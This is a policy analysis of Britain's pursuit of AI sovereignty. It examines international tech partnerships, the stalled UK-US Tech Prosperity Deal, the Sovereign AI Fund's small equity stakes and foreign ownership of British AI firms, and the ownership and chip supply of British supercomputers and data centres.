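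### The American and Chinese strategies

In comments published by Solicitors Journal, Shandro also said the United States was focused on frontier models and a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and was supporting this with rapid construction and exports. That was a good description in March 2026, but exports have since become less certain.

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American technology. When it signed a technology agreement with Britain in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" (White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025)). But in June 2026 Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and on 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies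 that build AI data centres in other countries. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* that he wanted the most advanced AI to remain in American hands. He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, so the tax may never be introduced. If it were, it would fall on the kind of investment that Britain has tried to attract.

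Shandro said that China lacks the leading AI chips and so concentrates on using AI in industry, which it expects to bring most of the economic growth. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which set targets for the spread of AI through the economy, supports the point about industry. The point about chips needs qualifying, because customers with headquarters in China bought $19.7 billion of Nvidia products in the year to January 2026, though some of these were weaker chips designed to comply with American export rules. Rosenberg and Rainey also mention the recent discovery that Nvidia processors had reached China despite a legal ban. By then, Nvidia's latest forecast excluded sales to China, according to Wraight (2026) in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

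Besides applying AI, China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop large general models. Of the countries discussed here, China comes closest to trying to build the whole stack, because it has already lost reliable access to foreign chips and its home market is big enough to support domestic suppliers. Britain has no comparable market, which is the main reason its ministers look to allies.

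### Joint work with middle powers

In her April speech, Kendall proposed closer work with "middle powers", countries with advanced economies but much less influence than the United States or China. She wanted them to invest together in parts of AI where they shared an advantage. Her model was the Quantum Development Group, in which 13 countries discuss how to develop quantum technology and coordinate investment. She also wanted them to cooperate on security, with AISI sharing its experience of testing models. Britain chairs an international network of similar institutes, and Kendall promised that it would publish best practice on testing in July.

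Britain already had several partnerships, including joint work with Canada on AI security and a digital partnership with Japan. The only sum Reeves mentioned for any of them was £6 million, for a quantum project with Germany. She announced no money for joint investment in AI.

Ministers signed or expanded several agreements over the following months:

- In June, Britain and Japan announced a Frontier Technology Partnership. The Prime Minister's Office's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026) lists the agreements it builds on, which date back to 1994 and cover semiconductors, cyber security and economic security.
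- In August, Andy Burnham and Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a declaration in Kyiv on an AI partnership that includes military uses, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*, reported.
- In October, Britain and Germany expanded their technology partnership. Woollacott (2026), in *UK and Germany target deeper tech collaboration with expanded deal*, mentions investment, jobs and the adoption of technologies such as quantum computing.

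These agreements make later projects easier, because officials get to know each other and settle legal questions in advance. Ukraine also has wartime experience of military AI that Britain lacks. But declarations do not give Britain a substitute for American models or Taiwanese chips. Advanced models are so expensive to train that joint investment would have to be far larger than the German quantum project to change who supplies Britain.

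*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign policy institute Chatham House, recommends "sovereignty by coalition" in public service technology as a cheaper place to start. Dozens of countries have similar needs in this area and similar worries about their suppliers. Britain has some experience of sharing software, since other governments have copied and adapted the code behind its gov.uk website. Sharing could reduce reliance on large suppliers because each government can run and change its own copy. It would help less with frontier models, which are much more expensive to build and go out of date quickly.

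### Closer ties with the European Union

Reeves's case for closer EU ties, another of her three "big choices", was mainly about trade and growth. It bears on AI sovereignty because a larger market would give British companies more customers, and so more reason to stay in Britain. Similar rules would also make it cheaper for them to sell in both Britain and the EU.

Peter Kyle, then business secretary, made the link more directly in June, when he told a conference in Brussels that Britain and the EU should explore a technology partnership like the one Britain had signed with the United States (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). By late November there were proposals for a "digital partnership" covering AI and cyber security, which industry groups welcomed (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

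Britain had already begun a more practical form of pooling in 2024, when it joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. Membership lets British researchers compete for some of the partnership's grants and take part in European supercomputing research, but it doesn't give them control over the machines.

### The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain's most prominent technology agreement is with the United States, the country it depends on most. Starmer and Trump signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments said they would run joint research programmes, share some public computing power, exchange staff between their AI testing institutes, and promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models".

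The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government set weak terms. It places no legal obligation on either side, requires neither to spend money, and lets either leave by giving notice. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, which allowed Washington to hold up cooperation on technology because of a dispute about something else.

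The United States suspended the deal within three months, as American officials confirmed in December 2025. British officials blamed demands for concessions in other areas of trade (Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025)). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) lists British rules on food and industrial goods among the American complaints. The think tank BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* concluded that the dependence was lopsided, because Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive to investors after Brexit, whereas the United States saw Britain as one partner among many.

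Talks restarted early in 2026, but the deal was still only partly revived in late October. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) identified two main obstacles: the Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. Trump had threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes, and his administration warned Britain that this was "not a bluff". In August, the government said it was willing to discuss the tax, Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*.

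American technology companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. Kirkwood notes that some of these pledges have since been abandoned. Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad could put others at risk.

Smaller agreements between Britain and the US have gone better. In September 2026 the two countries prepared to sign agreements combining AI and computing with research on fusion energy (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026)). The same month they announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems, which will bring together specialist teams from both defence ministries, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Cooperation seems to survive when both sides need it and nobody has tied it to a trade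 dispute.

The deal could still bring Britain useful research and investment, but it seems unlikely to lead to AI sovereignty. It encourages Britain to buy more American technology, and Washington has used it to seek changes in British law. If Britain gave up the tax or weakened its online safety rules in return for investment, it would lose some control over how technology companies operate in the country. Britain's close relationship with the United States also did not secure it an exemption from the June export ban.

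### Whether pooling reduces dependence

Pooling resources with allies reduces dependence when it creates a supplier that would not otherwise exist. Several countries could share the cost of a model or chip that none could afford alone, and guarantee the supplier enough customers to stay in business. Britain would still rely on others, but it would have an alternative if an American company or the US government cut it off.

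Pooling computing power protects countries much less when they depend on the same supplier. Britain's Isambard-AI and Germany's JUPITER supercomputers both use Nvidia processors. An agreement to share them would help if one country had a power cut or technical failure, but not for long if the United States restricted chip exports to Europe, because neither country could buy replacements.

Allies can also put themselves first in a crisis. The EU introduced controls on vaccine exports in January 2021, when it was short of doses and in dispute with AstraZeneca over deliveries. Britain would face a similar risk if it relied on German or Canadian AI systems, though several possible suppliers are still safer than one.

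A coalition might have more leverage than any of its members. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea makes advanced memory chips, Japan supplies important materials and Britain has Arm. An American government would have to think harder about cutting off one of these countries if the others had promised to respond. Kendall did not propose such a promise. It would be expensive to keep, and Washington would probably put pressure on each country separately, as it did with the Dutch.

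A more realistic project would be an open-weight model that several countries trained together on machines they already own. Each could keep a copy, so no partner could later take it away. The model would probably lag behind the best American ones, but it could keep important services working during a cut-off. Britain and most of its partners are weak in frontier models, so a shared model would be valuable, but Kendall's plan to invest where middle powers already "share an advantage" would tend to steer money away from it.

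## The Sovereign AI Fund and who owns British AI firms

Since April 2026 the British state has been buying shares in young AI companies through the Sovereign AI Fund. The fund offers them money, computing time and quick visas so that they can grow in Britain. But its stakes are small, and its published terms give it no power to stop a foreign takeover. Foreign investors already own or finance the companies that Reeves presented as British successes.

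### How the fund invests

The fund works like a venture capital firm. It buys shares in companies that will probably need several more rounds of funding, accepts that some will fail, and hopes a few will grow enough to pay for the rest. Travers Smith traces the idea to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that a state that takes early risks should keep shares in the companies it helps, so that taxpayers profit from the successes as well as paying for the failures.

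The fund's chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, and its managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is also a venture capitalist, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). At the launch, Kendall promised that an investment committee would choose companies without political interference (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). The fund has six priority sectors: computing infrastructure, foundation models, health, scientific discovery, AI safety and assurance, and physical and industrial AI, which includes robotics.

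The fund usually invests in a company's seed and Series A rounds, its first substantial fundraisings. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported that it was generally investing £5 million to £10 million at a time, either leading the round or following another investor.

In April 150sec, a technology news site, found that the fund's website offered investments of up to £20 million. By May the fund had published a lower maximum of £10 million in its strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (Sovereign AI, 2026), and in early December its website still offered £1 million to £10 million. The current maximum may not be strict, because in a note to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, officials called £1 million to £10 million "typical" and added that every company's circumstances would differ.

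The amount available for buying shares is less clear. The launch announcement, the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, mentions a £282 million offer to support research and development but does not explain whether this comes out of the £500 million. The unit plans to spend up to £160 million over four years on grants for shared assets such as datasets, and up to £100 million on new AI tools for public services. If the £282 million does come out of the £500 million, that left about £218 million for shares, enough for 21 investments at the £10 million ceiling.

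The size of the autumn top-up is also uncertain. HM Treasury announced an additional £60 million on 24 October, partly to let the fund move into physical and industrial AI, and Koopman reported the same figure on Budget day. But the Cabinet Office's November press release, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), put the Budget increase at £140 million. Sovereign AI's website now gives the fund's size as more than £600 million, which fits only the higher figure. The other £80 million may come from a different budget. The Treasury itemised its package, so £560 million is the safer total.

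The fund also works with the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank. The bank typically invests in private funds, which then choose companies, whereas Sovereign AI picks companies itself. According to Pinsent Masons, the government planned in its 2025 Spending Review for the two to support national champions together, and gave the bank almost £3 billion more. They have since invested alongside each other in two companies, each with its own money. The bank could become more important as companies grow too large for a £10 million investment to make much difference.

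### A million GPU hours and quick visas

Each company can also apply for up to one million GPU hours on the public supercomputers that make up the AI Research Resource. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI work. A company running 1,000 GPUs around the clock would use up a million hours in about 42 days.

Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) valued the first three million or so hours at £14 million, or about £4.70 an hour. A full allocation is therefore worth around £4.7 million, half as much as the largest equity investment, and the company gives up no shares for it. This is valuable to a start-up that wants to train a specialised model. It would not pay for a frontier model, since ai@cam estimates that training an advanced model costs more than £1 billion, over 200 times as much.

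Six companies received the first hours:

- Prima Mente, which builds biological models to study brain diseases;
- Cosine, which makes coding models for defence and other regulated industries;
- Cursive, which develops AI agents that keep learning while in use;
- Doubleword, which helps organisations run AI models on their own systems;
- Twig Bio, which uses AI in industrial biology;
- Odyssey, which trains models to simulate the physical world.

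Demand far exceeded supply. By June the unit had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million hours of computing time, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is roughly 22 times what the first six companies received, or about 7,600 processors running for a year. The unit responded by doubling the computing time available to start-ups, and has since closed the round. Because the computing time is free, the figure probably overstates what companies would pay for. Even so, it suggests that a shortage of compute is holding back more British start-ups than the fund can help.

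Kendall said at the launch that the fund had signed five "right of first refusal" deals. These let the fund invest when a company next raises money, before the company offers the stake to others. The public could then profit from the computing time it has provided, but the fund cannot veto a takeover or force a company to sell itself to the fund.

Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day, and the state pays for their first ten visas for research staff. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the costs the fund can refund, including the charge that migrants pay to use the health service. The fund will also pay the legal fees of a foreign start-up that wants to become a British company. All this costs the state little, and no private investor could offer such fast visa decisions.

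Travers Smith points out that the fund offers companies incentives to stay in Britain but does not require them to. The firm thinks this is probably right, because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. But it means the incentives have to compete with whatever investors in California offer each time a company raises money.

### The investments so far

The government named six companies that had sold shares to the fund between April and late November. It treats the amount the fund invested in each as commercially sensitive, so the only published figures are for whole funding rounds.

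| Company | Announced in 2026 | Product | Round and valuation | Co-investors named by government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | Software that makes different chips work together | No figures | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | AI that learns from its own experience | No figures | British Business Bank |
| Isomorphic Labs | May | AI for designing medicines | No figures | None |
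| OLIX | 30 July | Chips for running AI models | Nine-figure round; valued at over $1 billion | None |
| Fractile | 11 November | Chips for running AI models | Over £500 million; valued at over £5 billion | British Business Bank, CapitalG, Lightspeed, Redpoint |
| Agon | 23 November | Simulated battlefields for testing defence AI | $70 million; valued at $450 million | National Security Strategic Investment Fund, Northzone, Lakestar, XYZ, Lux Capital |

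In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), ministers described OLIX as the fifth company to receive equity investment from the fund, so by the summer it had made at least one more investment, in a company they did not name.

The valuations suggest that the state owns very little of these companies. A £10 million investment in Fractile would give the fund at most 0.2% of the company and make up about 2% of the round. The same sum would buy less than 1.4% of OLIX and around 3% of Agon. The fund may have exceeded its normal ceiling for Fractile, but buying a quarter of the company would have required £1.25 billion, about twice the fund's budget.

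Wise has answered critics of these sums by arguing that investments of this size can change a company's course. That is plausible for a new company with a dozen staff, but less so for OLIX, which had raised $220 million earlier in the year, or Fractile, which was on its third major round. Public money may have reassured other investors or brought useful contacts in government. But nobody can credit the fund with the companies' growth without knowing whether these rounds would have gone ahead without it.

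The co-investors also show how hard it is to separate British AI from American money. Ministers presented the Fractile round as a way to reduce reliance on overseas technology (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026), but one of the other investors, CapitalG, is the growth fund of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet also founded Isomorphic Labs, in 2021. Sovereign AI (2026) explained its investment in Isomorphic by emphasising the record of the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind. Isomorphic may well produce important medicines in London, but it is an odd choice for a fund that promises to make Britain less reliant on a few foreign technology giants.

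### Who owns the British successes

Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. The laboratory stayed in London and grew much larger with Google's money and computers than it could have alone. Google decides which products use DeepMind's research, who can buy them and where the models run. The researchers work and spend their salaries in Britain, but the country has no special claim on the technology.

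Arm was listed on the London Stock Exchange until the Japanese group SoftBank bought it for £24 billion in 2016. SoftBank made legally binding promises to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the British workforce within five years. Nvidia tried to buy Arm in 2020 but gave up in 2022, after competition authorities objected and the American regulator sued to stop the deal. SoftBank sold about a tenth of Arm's shares on Nasdaq in 2023 and kept the rest.

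Wayve is still independent but has relied heavily on foreign capital, including a $1.05 billion round in 2024 led by SoftBank, with Nvidia and Microsoft also investing. At the fund's launch, which Wayve hosted, Kendall listed Wayve's supporters as evidence that it was a world leader: Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Stellantis and the world's four leading semiconductor companies. These supporters give Wayve access to the carmakers and chips it needs to sell its driving software, so cutting it off from foreign money would weaken it.

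Reeves did not mention Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed chips to compete with Nvidia's and that investors valued at $2.8 billion in 2020. Graphcore had a well-regarded product and plenty of early funding, but it struggled to find enough customers. In 2024 it sold itself to SoftBank for a reported price of around $600 million, less than it had raised. A further £10 million from the state would not have saved it, and its history is a warning for OLIX and Fractile.

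An American company owns one of these four companies, SoftBank controls two, and the fourth depends on international investors. In its strategy, the fund cites DeepMind and Arm as successes but says British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad.

Foreign ownership has also benefited British AI. Before founding Ineffable, David Silver led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Senior DeepMind staff also founded Cursive. By buying DeepMind, Google helped to train and pay the people whose companies the state now supports. If DeepMind had stayed independent but short of money, it might have trained far fewer of them.

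### What a small stake lets the state block

In British company law, a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, which a company needs to change its constitution. A shareholder with more than 50% can usually appoint and remove directors. The state can do neither with a stake of 1% or 3%. Many start-ups also have "drag-along" clauses, which let a majority that accepts a takeover bid force the other shareholders to sell on the same terms. The state might therefore have to sell a small stake even if ministers disliked the deal.

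Investors can negotiate stronger rights by contract. Venture capital firms often get a say over a sale or a change of business, although several investors usually have to act together to use it. The fund says it invests on market terms, so it probably receives similar protections. Its published terms include no veto over a sale, no special share and no duty to keep the headquarters, staff or intellectual property in Britain. The individual contracts are private and may go further, but neither the fund nor ministers have claimed they do.

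The fund also defines a British company loosely. In the OLIX announcement, the Cabinet Office described supported companies as "firmly anchored" in Britain if their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of their staff were there. A company could meet that test even if its owners and main business were elsewhere. Odyssey, for instance, has British founders and a large British team but also operates in California.

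One way to gain more control would be a golden share, which gives its holder specific powers however small the stake. The British government's golden share in BAE Systems, the defence company, protects rules that the chief executive must be British and that no foreign investor may control more than 15% of the votes. When a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the United States took a golden share that gave it a veto over moving the steelmaker's headquarters or shifting production abroad.

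A golden share in an AI start-up could let ministers block a sale that would take an important product out of British control. It would also put off early investors, who make most of their money when a company is sold or listed on a stock market. If ministers could reject the highest bidder, those investors would pay less for their shares or choose another company. The best founders have the most alternatives, so they would be the first to refuse the state's money. That is a good reason not to demand golden shares everywhere, but a weaker one when a company supplies the armed forces or runs part of the health service.

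The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers stronger powers without any shareholding. The process has three main steps:

1. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive areas, which include types of AI, computing hardware and quantum technology. Ministers can also call in smaller deals that would give the buyer material influence, as well as purchases of assets such as intellectual property.
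2. Officials assess whether the deal threatens national security.
3. Ministers can approve the deal, attach conditions, block it, or reverse it if it has already happened.

In 2022, ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. They had the same powers when SoftBank bought Graphcore, but that sale went ahead.

The difference follows from the legal test, which requires ministers to identify a risk to national security. Losing a promising company or its future tax payments is not enough. Ministers have mainly blocked buyers with links to China or Russia, and have tended to impose conditions on buyers from friendly countries. Yet most likely bidders for a British AI start-up are American. Blocking one could also provoke a trade dispute with Washington at a time when Britain wants American investment.

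The Act is also weak when a company's main asset is its people, because a rival can hire the founders and leading engineers without buying the business. If the deal included a licence for the company's technology, ministers could examine the licence, but they could not order the staff to stay.

Ministers would also face a conflict of interest. Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for the fund, told EMEA Finance that it would make a return for the Exchequer. Venture funds make returns by selling their shares in start-ups, and an American technology company may well offer the best price for a successful British one. The government might then have to decide whether to block a sale from which its own fund would profit.

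A more limited right might be easier to negotiate. The fund could ask companies to guarantee that, after a takeover, British public services could keep using the product for several years, with access to the code or designs needed to maintain it. Investors could still sell, and Britain would have time to find an alternative. Such a guarantee would work better for software that customers run themselves than for a model that runs on the supplier's servers.

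### Whether bigger companies make Britain less dependent

The companies whose products would most directly reduce dependence have received compute awards rather than announced equity investments. Doubleword's customers can run AI models on their own secure systems instead of a foreign cloud. Cosine's models can work inside a customer's network with no outside connection. If a foreign supplier cut off access, customers who had already installed these products could keep using them, provided they had the hardware and, for Doubleword's customers, a model they were entitled to run.

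Callosum could also reduce organisations' dependence on Nvidia. Many stay with Nvidia partly because they have built their software around its chips. If Callosum's platform lets them mix chips from several manufacturers, switching will become easier. This requires good alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but they don't all have to be British.

OLIX and Fractile hope to provide such alternatives. When the fund invested in OLIX, Narayan said that countries which build chips "will build leverage". But both companies mainly design chips, so they would still rely on foreign factories. They also have to find large customers, and the government hopes to help by buying some of their hardware.

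Ineffable is the most ambitious of the research companies, and if Silver's methods work, it might one day compete with the American laboratories. It is also the kind of company those laboratories would most like to buy. Isomorphic and Twig Bio could be valuable to medicine and manufacturing, but their success would not give a British bank or hospital another general-purpose model. Agon could give the armed forces a European place to test autonomous systems, although its founders speak of sovereignty for Europe rather than for Britain alone.

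The claim that growing British companies will reduce dependence is therefore true of only some of these firms, and only if British customers adopt the product, it keeps working when foreign supplies stop, and a new owner cannot withdraw it. A company's valuation is not evidence that it meets these conditions. If Fractile sold all its chips to American data centres, it could be worth £50 billion and Britain would still be as dependent as before.

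The government's definition makes this easy to overlook. In a December 2025 letter to the Commons science committee, Kendall described sovereign capability as having "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". By that standard, a big exporter counts as a success regardless of who uses its products. A more useful measure would be the number of essential services that could switch from a foreign AI supplier to a British one within, say, three months.

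Some in the industry doubt that British ownership should be the priority. In IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026), George Tziahanas of the data company Archive360 argued that customers would do better to keep the option of using several suppliers than to build a fully domestic model. Two competing foreign suppliers do protect a customer if either fails, but they offer less protection if both are American and Washington imposes restrictions.

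### A small fund in a large market

The fund's original £500 million equals about 8% of the £6 billion of venture capital that British AI start-ups raised in 2025. Spread over four years, it would be £125 million a year, or 2%, and less if the unit spends part of it on grants and contracts. The fund is therefore too small to change the total amount of money available to British AI by much.

Supporters of the Sovereign AI Fund think its small investments could have a large effect if it finds good companies before others do and brings them compute and customers. Its strategy is to concentrate on areas where Britain could win and attract private capital, instead of trying to outspend larger economies. Investing early also buys more influence for each pound. If a start-up is worth £25 million after a funding round, £5 million buys 20% of it. In Fractile's latest round, the same £5 million would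 have bought no more than 0.1%. Travers Smith adds that when a government becomes an early customer, it signals the company's quality to other investors.

The usual reply is that Britain is short of growth-stage funding. Travers Smith argues that British companies can find seed money but struggle later, when they may need hundreds of millions of pounds, and that the fund "does not obviously fix that". The EU's planned Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to invest at least €100 million in a single company, nearly nine times Sovereign AI's ceiling. *The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Unit*, a commentary by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, likewise welcomed the fund but argued that Britain's position as a technology leader needs much more.

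If the ceiling were raised, five investments of €100 million would use up about £435 million, leaving little for anyone else, and would still not give the state control of a company as valuable as Fractile. The British Business Bank and pension funds are better placed to provide growth capital. The critics are right about the gap in growth capital, but the case for early investment doesn't depend on the fund filling it. The more serious mistake would be to invest early and then let foreign investors finance and eventually buy the companies because British growth capital is lacking.

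*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a group of technology and defence executives wrote to Burnham and Narayan in September 2026, calling for at least £20 billion over five years. That is more than 30 times the size of the fund even after its top-up, but the two sums aren't directly comparable because the executives wanted a mixture of public investment, guaranteed purchases and co-investment with private companies. They wanted the money to go mainly on compute, power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. They also asked for a faster route for buying sovereign AI.

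The signatories stand to gain from this spending, since firms such as Cosine, BT and the consultancies PA Consulting and Kainos could win some of the contracts. Four other signatories have foreign parents or headquarters: HPE is American, Leonardo Italian, Telefónica Tech Spanish and Sopra Steria French. Contracts from a large "sovereign" programme would therefore not automatically go to British-owned firms, though the signatories' interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

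However, the letter addresses a weakness in the fund. Shares in a start-up may earn the public a profit, but the state could use a data centre it owns during a crisis, even if every promising start-up had been sold by then.

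## Supercomputers, data centres and who controls them

A state-owned data centre would be useful in a crisis, provided the state could keep it running. Reeves wanted enough computing power in Britain to protect sensitive data, withstand global shocks and support AI adoption. The government is paying for two large supercomputers and leaving most of the other capacity to private companies. Britain controls its public machines in almost every respect except the supply of chips. It has less control over private data centres, and two of the best-known projects have had problems, partly because of electricity.

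### Five meanings of "domestic"

Ministers tend to call computing power "sovereign" when it is in Britain. But a machine can be British, or not, in at least five ways:

- Location: where the machine stands. British courts and ministers can reach a building in Bristol but not one in Virginia.
- Ownership: who can sell the machine, move it or decide who uses it.
- Operation: who has the staff and passwords to run it from day to day.
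- Chips: who makes the processors, and so who can supply replacements and software updates.
- Law: which governments can give the operator orders. Every operator in Britain must obey British law, but a foreign company must usually obey its own government as well.

Reeves's three reasons for wanting domestic compute depend on different items in this list. Sensitive data is safest when a British organisation runs the machine and no foreign government can demand the data. A long ban on chip exports would affect even a machine that Britain owned and operated. Adoption mostly requires enough capacity at a reasonable price, and a business that wants an AI system to answer customers' emails may not care who owns the processors.

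| Machine or site | Location | Owner | Operator | Chips | Law binding the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol | University of Bristol, with public money | University of Bristol | Nvidia | British |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Edinburgh | UKRI | EPCC, at the University of Edinburgh | Not announced | British |
| New AIRR supercomputer | Britain, site not announced | Publicly funded, owner not announced | A British research organisation or partnership | An established supplier, plus newer designs | British |
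| Growth Zone site at Cobalt Park, as planned for Stargate UK | North Tyneside | Private companies | Nscale, a British company | Nvidia | British for Nscale, American for its customer OpenAI |
| AMD's commitment, for example the Zenith supercomputer | Cambridge | University of Cambridge, with public money | University of Cambridge | AMD | British |
| Nebius's data centres | Several British sites | Nebius, a Dutch company | Nebius | Nvidia | British, Dutch and EU |

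The public machines are British on four of the five tests, which matters most for deciding who gets to use them. The government will keep control of the access policy for the new AI Research Resource (AIRR) supercomputer, for example, whichever organisation runs the site. In an emergency, ministers could presumably give its time to the health service or the armed forces without asking a company's permission. They have no such right at Cobalt Park or at Nebius's sites.

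### Two supercomputers at the same price

The government has promised £750 million for each of two supercomputers. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the one in Edinburgh will mainly do modelling and simulation, for example of the climate or new materials. The other, due by 2030, is for the AIRR and is designed to run AI. Blackman's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* wrongly combines them into a single machine that would open in Edinburgh by 2030.

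Edinburgh is further ahead. EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine, reports in *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) that construction began in June and the building is due to be ready in autumn 2027. Builders had completed the frame by September, and EPCC (2026) expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. The machine should be about fifty times as powerful as ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. Narayan, the AI minister, said it would let British researchers get the computing power they needed at home "rather than relying on others".

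Less than half of the £750 million will buy the computer itself. UKRI's notice to suppliers, published on the Cabinet Office (2026) tender service, put the budget for the system at £300 million to £330 million. According to Universities Scotland, many suppliers had assumed the whole sum was for the machine, but it must also cover electricity, staff and the last parts of the data centre.

UKRI originally planned to choose a supplier by public tender. On 30 July it announced that the contract was exempt from the usual procurement rules, citing recent government guidance on national security. It probably meant the drive announced in June in HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* (2026). Civil Service World's *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security* (2026) lists AI infrastructure among the supply chains the guidance was meant to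 strengthen.

The exemption gives UKRI more freedom to reject a supplier it doesn't trust, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the price is fair. UKRI still can't choose a British supplier, because no British company builds supercomputers on this scale. In 2025 UKRI arranged to meet the large manufacturers at a conference in St Louis, Missouri.

In July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) asked British research organisations whether they could host the AIRR machine, and ruled out sites abroad. The first phase should open in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts of power. By the 2029/30 financial year the whole machine would need 20 to 30 megawatts.

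The government will spend £150 million of the machine's budget on new types of chip under an advance market commitment, £250 million on more specialised hardware, and £350 million on the data centre, related infrastructure and equipment from an established supplier. In December it awarded most of the £150 million to three British chip companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The machine will therefore depend less on any one chipmaker than Isambard-AI does. But the established supplier's processors will do the general-purpose work, and the obvious candidates to supply them, Nvidia and AMD, are American.

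### How far the AIRR has grown

In its July 2025 Compute Roadmap, the UK government promised more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. DSIT measures progress in exaFLOPs, each equal to a billion billion calculations a second. Capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, chiefly because Isambard-AI opened, and the target for 2030 is 420.

The government is therefore counting from 2025, after Isambard-AI had opened. Counting from 2024 would make the target a 210-fold increase. Starting from 2025 is to the government's credit, since it could have set itself an easier target by including Isambard-AI in the promised growth.

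An exaFLOP figure depends on how precise the calculations are. EPCC says the Edinburgh machine will manage at least one exaFLOP and will be the most powerful in Britain, although Isambard-AI alone accounts for most of the AIRR's 21 exaFLOPs. The AIRR figure is higher because AI can use much less precise arithmetic than a climate model, and chips do less precise calculations much faster. On the precise arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use, Isambard-AI manages only about a fifth of an exaFLOP. The AIRR could also get closer to 420 exaFLOPs simply by counting even less precise calculations on newer chips.

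The AIRR's published total is still 21 exaFLOPs, or 5% of the target. The main addition in 2026 is Zenith, a supercomputer at Cambridge. In January, DSIT said Cambridge's capacity would be six times larger by the spring. Even if Cambridge had provided all of the AIRR's 2 exaFLOPs in 2024, this increase would raise the national total to at most about 31 exaFLOPs, or 7% of the target. In late July, DSIT still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn, Cambridge's older machine, as current parts of the AIRR, and described Zenith as further capacity it had helped to fund.

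Most of the growth will therefore have to come from the new machine. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a 30-megawatt machine would add roughly 126 exaFLOPs, leaving the AIRR well short of 420 exaFLOPs. To reach that total, the new machine would need to be about three times as efficient as Isambard-AI. Chips have improved quickly enough to make that realistic, but the government would have to open the second phase on time.

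DSIT has also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, which, with the £750 million for the new machine, makes a total of up to £1 billion. Ministers called the £750 million "new" in June, but most of it probably comes from the sum in the 2025 roadmap. Cloud capacity would be quicker to add than a supercomputer, but if the AIRR rents it from a private company, Britain will not own all the capacity counted in the exaFLOP figure.

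The AIRR offers free computing time to researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies. One company, Astronomical AI, has used Isambard-AI to develop tools for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy. But the AIRR is mainly for research and development. Britain relies on private data centres to run the AI systems that banks, shops and hospitals use every day.

### Growth Zones and the private deals

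The five AI Growth Zones are in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire. Developers get easier planning and access to power, and those in Scotland and the North East also get cheaper electricity. DSIT credits the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The investment figure mostly measures what companies have promised to spend, and some of the most prominent promises now look doubtful.

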